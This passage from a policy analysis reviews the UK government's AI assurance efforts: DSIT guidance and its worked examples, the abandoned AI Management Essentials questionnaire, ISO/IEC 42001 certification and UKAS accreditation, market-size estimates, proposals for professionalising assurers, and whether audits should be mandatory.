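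The guide illustrates six techniques with six invented cases, all of which end well. An education platform, a waste company and a manufacturer each finish with a clearer understanding of their risks, effects or obligations. A technology company gets its certificates, and a bank checks its mortgage software. Only the recruitment audit finds a specific fault, which the auditor helps to fix. No company abandons a system. The cases include no costs, durations or measurements, so a manager would learn what a bias audit is but not how long it takes.

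In the bank example, DSIT wrongly claims that formal verification guarantees that the bank will find every risk or error before it starts using the system. A proof covers only the properties that somebody has specified. The bank might prove that a higher income, with everything else equal, never lowers an applicant's score. Even with that proof, the model could underrate self-employed people or rely on house prices from before a crash. A bank that believed DSIT's claim might skip the tests that would find those faults.

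A table near the middle of the guide is also confusing. For each of three things an organisation may want to demonstrate, it gives a technique, a provider and a yardstick. For an organisation that wants to show it understands the risks of AI it is buying, DSIT recommends an algorithmic impact assessment. The provider is an accredited body, but the yardstick is "(Self) assessment against proprietary framework or responsible AI toolkit". An outside body cannot carry out a self-assessment, so the reader can't tell whether to hire one. The waste company in the guide's example does the work itself with a questionnaire adapted from a public source, which suggests that hiring an accredited body is unnecessary.

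DSIT called the guide "a living, breathing document" and promised on its landing page to update it regularly. In July 2026 that page still listed only the original publication date. Parts of the text are now out of date. It describes ChatGPT as a system that uses GPT-4, and it refers to the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

The guide's lack of detail is reasonable in an introduction for beginners. Textbooks also use invented cases because real ones are messy, and the guide sends readers to the Portfolio for real ones. It warns twice that assurance is no "silver bullet", and its definitions and three steps are a good start for someone who has never heard of an impact assessment. But being an introduction doesn't excuse its mistakes, because beginners are the readers least able to notice that a claim about mathematical proof is too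 strong.

### Guidance for recruiters

The guide said that further guidance for particular sectors would follow "shortly". The first instalment, DSIT's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024), came out six weeks later, on 25 March, and is for employers that buy AI from suppliers. The data protection and equality regulators contributed to it, as did recruitment bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute (which studies the social effects of data and AI) and the autism charity Autistica.

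The recruitment guidance is much more practical than the Introduction. DSIT follows a purchase through four stages: before the employer seeks bids, while it chooses a supplier, during a pilot, and once the system is in use. For each stage, DSIT lists questions and techniques that could answer them. Before seeking bids, an employer should ask whether AI suits the problem. It should then ask suppliers what data trained the model and how accurate the model is for different groups, with reference to British law and demographics. A pilot should include jobseekers from different backgrounds, because a model can behave differently on a new employer's applicants. Once the system is in use, the employer should keep testing it and give applicants a way to report problems.

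One example concerns software that scores CVs and cover letters. The supplier's bias audit covers sex, ethnicity, age and disability, and finds that disabled or neurodivergent applicants may be at a disadvantage. The employer buys the software anyway but sends anyone who declares a disability to a human reviewer, and the supplier agrees to repeat the audit every six months. This arrangement depends on applicants declaring a disability to a possible employer, which some will be reluctant to do. In DSIT's example, the employer advertises the alternative route clearly, but applicants who don't declare a disability are still scored by software that may disadvantage them.

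Another example shows how an average can mislead. A supplier states that its software transcribes 97% of native English speakers' words correctly. The employer has it tested on recordings of native and non-native speakers together, and it scores 95%. Human transcribers manage 90%, so the employer buys it. But if non-native speakers spoke a fifth of the words and the software still scored 97% for native speakers, it would have scored only 87% for non-native speakers, below the human benchmark. The employer should have asked for the two scores separately, as DSIT recommends elsewhere in the guidance.

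None of the employers in the examples decides against using a system. One system infers emotions from applicants' faces, and although applicants said they would not expect or necessarily want this, the employer keeps the system, explains it and lets people opt out. DSIT also does not state how large a difference between groups is too large, so a recruiter with the ratios from the worked example would still not know whether the difference was acceptable. DSIT does explain the duty to make reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants, and accepts that sometimes the only adequate adjustment is to remove the AI from the process.

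The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit promised in *How AI assurance can support trustworthy AI in recruitment* (2024) to work with industry bodies on adoption of the guidance and to monitor uptake of assurance techniques. Ten months later, its staff announced that their work would move elsewhere.

Matching guidance does not appear to have followed for finance or vehicles, the other two sectors in the temperature check. DSIT had promised sector guidance "shortly", but by February 2026 it saw only possible value in exploring it.

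### AI Management Essentials

DSIT's other follow-up was AI Management Essentials (AIME), a questionnaire that firms of any size in any sector could use to assess their own management of AI. It covered their procedures rather than their AI products. DSIT published a draft for consultation on 6 November 2024.

The draft, DSIT's *AI Management Essentials tool (accessible)* (2024), has ten sections under three headings.

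| Heading | Sections |
|---|---|
| Internal processes | AI system record; AI policy; fairness |
| Managing risks | Impact assessment; risk assessment; data management; bias mitigation; data protection |
| Communication | Issue reporting; third-party communication |

Most questions have two or three possible answers, such as "Yes, for all", "Yes, for some" and "Not for any". The first questions cover basics, such as whether the firm has a list of the AI systems it uses. Some are demanding, such as whether the firm has defined conditions under which it would stop using a system. Stopping the use of a system does not come up in any of the Introduction's examples. DSIT planned to add a rating for each section and recommendations based on the answers, and raised the possibility of using AIME in government purchasing.

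In this questionnaire, DSIT asks whether a firm has clear definitions of fairness, ways to detect unfair outcomes and a schedule for reviewing them. It doesn't ask for the definitions or the latest test results, so the company with the recruitment sift could truthfully answer "yes" throughout even if its software passed one ethnic group at 0.68 times the rate of another. A firm with no definition of fairness skips the questions about detecting and monitoring unfairness, although it probably needs them most.

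DSIT received 65 responses by the end of January 2025 and published its reply on 6 February 2026. According to DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026), the vast majority of respondents considered AIME valuable and its structure sensible. Their main complaint was that one questionnaire could not suit both a small firm that uses a chatbot and a large one that builds models. They wanted different routes through it, plainer language, templates and practical recommendations. Some pointed out that buyers of ready-made AI often can't see a supplier's training data, yet the draft included a question about whether they had records of its "full extent".

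Other organisations published similar views. In the University of Southampton's *Responsible AI UK Response to the AIME Tool Consultation*, a research network broadly supported the tool but asked for more precision and clearer terms. *Our response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials tool*, from CIPD, the professional body for human resources, describes the tool as clear but suggests more support for small firms if the government makes AIME part of its purchasing.

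An overwhelming majority of respondents told DSIT that requiring suppliers to complete AIME when bidding for contracts would give them a strong incentive to manage AI well. Most also thought it could harm competition by burdening small firms. Respondents added that somebody would have to audit the answers, since suppliers that want a contract have a reason to overstate how well they manage AI. DSIT didn't publish the numbers behind these majorities, and its 65 self-selected respondents cannot represent British business.

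Despite the favourable responses, DSIT announced that it "will not be publishing AIME". It accepted that the scope had been too broad and said that future guidance would focus on small and medium-sized firms that use AI. Most respondents had asked for AIME to be adapted, and many had suggested how. DSIT also rejected requests to tie the tool to particular laws and standards, because there are so many and they change so quickly. The unrevised Introduction shows how hard it is to keep up with them, but DSIT's decision leaves small firms to work out for themselves which rules apply. DSIT set no date for the replacement guidance, and the government abolished the department five months later.

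## Standards bodies, the AI Standards Hub and who checks the assurers

DSIT writes in the Introduction that "without standards we have advice, not assurance", but customers need more than standards. A standards body such as ISO publishes requirements. A certifier, often a private company, checks whether an organisation meets them and issues a certificate if it does. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredits certifiers that it finds competent and impartial. Certifiers can work without accreditation, so a certificate alone doesn't show that anybody has checked the certifier.

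### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

This chain is now in place for ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for AI management systems. A management system here means the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI. According to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, the standard has requirements on leadership, risk management, operational controls, performance evaluation and continual improvement. Certifiers must meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems.

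A customer learns about the organisation from a certificate, but very little about any one of its AI systems. A certifier assessing the company whose recruitment software passed one ethnic group at 0.68 times the rate of another would ask who is responsible for the software, whether the company has assessed its risks, and what happens when monitoring finds a problem. With good answers, the company could be certified while the ratio was still 0.68, because the standard doesn't set a pass mark for fairness or accuracy. Certification makes it more likely that somebody will notice the gap and deal with it, which helps a buyer, but the buyer still needs the test results.

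UKAS has not always kept to this distinction. When it announced its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, it described the standard as a framework for "ensuring that systems are safe, transparent and aligned with recognised principles", which no management standard can do.

Accreditation has moved quickly. When DSIT published its roadmap for third-party assurance in September 2025, UKAS was still running a pilot. Seven certifiers were close to finishing, another 12 were applying, and UKAS staff were watching audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. BSI, the British standards body, which also sells certification, was the first to be accredited. It announced this on 17 November and said it also held the Dutch equivalent (BSI, 2025). LRQA has since been accredited, as has ISOQAR, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026).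 The pilot is over, and UKAS now handles applications routinely.

UKAS has also begun to accredit bodies that certify people. In the roadmap, DSIT complained that no certificates of skill in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. Less than a year later, PECB (2026), a training and certification company, announced that UKAS had accredited two of its qualifications on 18 August. PECB described them as covering people who implement and audit "AI systems", but both concern ISO/IEC 42001. They are evidence that the holder can set up or audit the management of AI, but the holder need not have tested a model.

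### The AI Standards Hub

Standards are hard to find and slow to write, and most of the people who write them have employers who can give them time to attend meetings. The government conceived and funds the AI Standards Hub to help with these problems. Three organisations run it: the Alan Turing Institute, BSI and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national institute for measurement science.

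The Hub's website has a searchable database of AI standards, called the Observatory, and an e-learning course. The course includes an introductory module on AI assurance that the Turing Institute wrote with the CDEI. When the Portfolio opened in 2023, Scott's *Introducing CDEI's Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques* recommended using both resources alongside it. A reader could find a bias audit in the Portfolio, then use the Observatory to look up the standards that define what the audit should measure. According to NPL's *Trustworthy AI*, the Hub also holds events where people working on standards can meet, and researches where British and international efforts should go next.

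A database is a sensible way to help firms like the vehicle companies that didn't know in 2022 which standards existed. Getting a wider range of organisations to help write standards is more difficult. If large developers fill the committees, they may agree on a way to measure bias that suits them, and a small firm or a disability charity will have to accept it. DSIT said in 2024 that the Hub helps British organisations to take part by sharing knowledge, building a community and doing research, but it didn't say how many small firms or charities had joined a committee as a result. The Hub's effect on who writes the standards is therefore unknown. Comparing committee membership before and after the Hub opened would be a fairly simple test.

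### A market of 524 firms

In DSIT's 2024 report, the consultancy Frontier Economics made the first estimate of the size of the British assurance market. The consultancy found 524 firms, which employed about 12,600 people on assurance and contributed £1.01 billion in gross value added (GVA), the value of what firms produce minus the cost of what they buy in.

| Type of firm | Number |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 |
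| Diversified firms, which sell assurance among other things | 182 |
| Specialised assurance companies | 84 |
| Firms that use AI and assure it in-house | 33 |

The largest group builds AI itself, which is awkward for a government that wants more independent checking. The 84 specialists contributed £0.36 billion of the total. DSIT noted that an earlier government study had found only 17 specialists in 2023, but part of the rise may reflect differences in how the two studies searched. In the roadmap, DSIT gave the number of firms as more than 524 in the foreword but 161 in the introduction, and attributed the lower number to the same 2024 analysis.

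The forecasts are even less reliable. In 2024 DSIT projected a market of £6.53 billion by 2035. Ten months later the projection for the same year was £18.8 billion, nearly three times as much. The two figures appear to rest on different assumptions. According to Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, the lower one assumes that growth continues at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of the present barriers persist. DSIT made the higher one conditional on removing the barriers to widespread adoption of AI. So the increase doesn't show that the market did better than expected between the two publications. The market would have to grow about 18% a year from £1.01 billion in 2024 to reach the lower figure, and about 30% a year to reach the higher one.

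Ministers blurred the difference between what the market could be worth with the barriers in place and without them. In the foreword to the 2024 report, the technology secretary said the market could pass £6.53 billion "if action is taken", although the analysis behind the figure assumed that many barriers would remain. DSIT didn't explain in the roadmap how it had calculated £18.8 billion, so nobody can check that figure without the model. A minister's written answer to UK Parliament repeated the £18.8 billion as what the market could be worth if the barriers fell.

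*Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024) separately estimated that British companies could earn £18 billion a year by 2030. It took a forecast that the world market would reach $276 billion and assumed Britain would win 8.5% of it, its share of the cyber security market in 2022. That forecast has the world market starting at $1.6 billion in 2023, so it would have to more than double every year for seven years. DSIT's estimate of £1.01 billion for Britain is about $1.35 billion at the paper's exchange rate. That is more than four-fifths of the forecast's world total for the year before, so the two studies must be counting different things.

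### Three ways to check the assurers

Customers have little means of telling a good assurer from a bad one. DSIT acknowledged in the roadmap that the quality of what British assurers sell was unclear. It cited the World Privacy Forum's review as evidence, writing that as many as 38% of AI governance tools might use harmful metrics, but some of the tools counted in that figure only mentioned the metrics.

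DSIT considered three remedies but left the certification of AI products out of scope, so a hospital could not use any of them to find out whether a particular piece of software was good enough.

| Option | What gets checked | Attraction | DSIT's doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | The person who does the work | Customers can recognise qualified staff, and newcomers have a route into the field | It needs good training and an agreed scope |
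| Process certification | A method, such as a firm's procedure for bias audits | Services become more consistent and easier to sell abroad | It is slow and costly, and methods are still changing |
| Accreditation | The assurance firm | The firm gets a recognised mark of quality | Services vary too much, and there are few standards to check them against |

DSIT chose the first because it thought the market too immature for the other two. Officially certifying a bias audit method might suggest that experts had agreed on it when they hadn't, and discourage firms from improving it. DSIT also drew a lesson from cyber security, where certification under the international Common Criteria scheme took six months to a year on average and many firms gave up because of the cost. A profession can start with smaller steps, such as a code of ethics and a list of skills. DSIT's model was the UK Cyber Security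 Council, which sets competence standards for people in that field.

None of the three options would supply the missing standard for how large a gap between groups is acceptable, but a profession can still help, for instance by forbidding members to audit software they helped to repair and expelling those who do.

Some people want DSIT's third option sooner. In *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, techUK says that confusion about what assurers offer is holding back demand in those sectors, and recommends certification schemes for providers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, suggest that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, should help set requirements for assurers that work on critical infrastructure. UKAS would then certify the firms that met them. This would avoid the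 difficulty of writing one set of requirements for every kind of assurer, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that it would take the Institute beyond its present remit.

### The consortium, the fund and the measurement centre

Nine months after the roadmap, in June 2026, the government launched the consortium that is to prepare the new profession. BCS leads it, and the other founding members include UKAS, BSI, NPL, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute. BCS lists five pieces of work for the first year:

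- a framework of the skills an assurer needs
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering the people who follow it
- requirements on the information that assurers need from their clients
- recommendations on data standards and on making British qualifications compatible with foreign ones
- recommendations on how the profession should grow and gain formal recognition

These are due by about mid-2027. BCS had called for a register of AI assurance professionals before DSIT wrote the roadmap, and as a membership body it stands to gain from one. None of the founding members is a hospital, bank or employer that buys assurance, although techUK leads an industry advisory group. Because the code will be voluntary, an assurer who loses a place on the register could keep trading.

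The roadmap also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. Most of the money seems to have gone instead to a Centre for AI Measurement at NPL, which the government announced in January 2026 with £10.5 million of public money. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, described the centre as a central pillar of the fund. If all £10.5 million comes out of the fund, about £500,000 is left for everyone else. DSIT spent roughly that much on its 2024 Fairness Innovation Challenge, which paid four teams to develop ways of auditing AI for bias. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry last updated in July, still describes a fund for research, pilot projects and prototypes but doesn't mention an open round.

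DSIT gave NPL the contract without a competition, on the grounds that, for technical reasons, only NPL could do the work. The contract runs from April 2026 to March 2030. According to Find Tender's official procurement notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the centre's tasks include researching how to evaluate highly capable AI and helping companies validate new assurance products.

Standards and qualifications both depend on measurement, though the need for it is less obvious. Suppose a hospital tests its tumour software on 200 scans that contain tumours, and the software finds 180 of them, a detection rate of 90%. With so few scans, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 85% to 94%, so the test can't confirm that the software meets a minimum of 88%. The calculation also assumes that future patients and scanners will resemble those in the test. Crick (2026) writes in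 *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that, for any test, a buyer has to know the conditions, the uncertainty and how far the result applies elsewhere.

In September 2026 NPL asked assurers, developers, buyers, researchers and regulators what they could not yet test, what stood in the way, and where public support would help. The call closed on 9 October, and the centre plans to use the answers to help decide which problems to tackle first. NPL scheduled the centre's official launch for 10 November. The contract has more than three years left, so it is too early to judge the centre by its results.

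This work continued after the change of government in July 2026. NPL opened its call for evidence after DSIT was abolished, and Kanishka Narayan, who had announced the consortium in June, remained the minister responsible for AI. He now attends Cabinet, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights welcomed the continuity.

### Should assurance stay voluntary?

The government's own economic research contains a good argument for making AI assurance compulsory. Frontier Economics listed "positive externalities" among the reasons the market is smaller than it could be. When a company pays for a bias audit, much of the benefit goes to job applicants, who pay nothing, so without a requirement companies will buy fewer audits than would be best for everyone. DSIT found that most customers buy assurance to protect their reputations, which gives a little-known firm much less reason to pay for it than a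 well-known bank.

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways therefore want mandatory standards where the risks are significant, such as in critical infrastructure. They compare these to emissions standards, which created demand for cleaner technology. Assurers also see law as a source of work. In *Going pro?*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts, who named regulation as a significant driver of professionalisation and thought market forces could also help. People who sell or study assurance have an interest in rules that require it, but their view is consistent with the economic argument.

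Another weakness of a voluntary system is that a client or its supplier can refuse to give an auditor the information it needs, which may include the training data, the model or the records of how staff supervise it. A private auditor without government backing has less leverage than the government's AI Security Institute, which itself has no legal power to make companies hand over models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from the Institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The Institute regained access after 17 days.

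The Joint Committee on Human Rights made a related complaint about liability, saying that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass responsibility to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot the risks. The committee called for an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. If developers carried more of the liability, they would have a stronger reason to pay for checks and share the results.

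Making audits compulsory would not settle who chooses and pays the auditor. Groves and colleagues reserve the term "third-party" for reviewers with no contract with the organisation under review. By that definition, the auditor the recruitment company hired is a second party, and so are many of the firms that the government calls third-party assurers. An auditor who depends on a client for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient, however well qualified it is. Groves and colleagues mention an alternative from other fields, where an institution such as a government appoints the auditor. The consortium's code is supposed to cover independence, but clients would still pay their auditors.

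The main argument for waiting is the state of the standards. A law that required bias audits today would either let auditors choose the method or prescribe one that experts still dispute. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed said standards already narrow what assurers look at. They also warned that certifying professionals might not make assurance more effective, and disagreed about who should certify them. Compulsory audits would cost small firms proportionately more, as respondents to the AIME consultation feared.

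Ministers have not rejected legislation altogether. When asked in November 2024 about the role of law in driving the assurance market, the minister Feryal Clark replied that assurance helps organisations show they comply with existing and future rules (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). DSIT said that month that the government intended to place binding requirements on the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI. By July 2025, Groves and colleagues described the proposed bill's prospects as uncertain. In its September 2026 report, the human rights committee put the question of legislation to the government again, with two months to respond.

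The argument that standards are immature is a good reason not to set a pass mark for every AI system, but a weaker reason to leave assurers' access to information voluntary. Parliament could require suppliers of high-risk systems to give a qualified assurer the information needed for a check, and to tell customers what the check found, even before there is agreement on how large a gap in results between two groups is acceptable.
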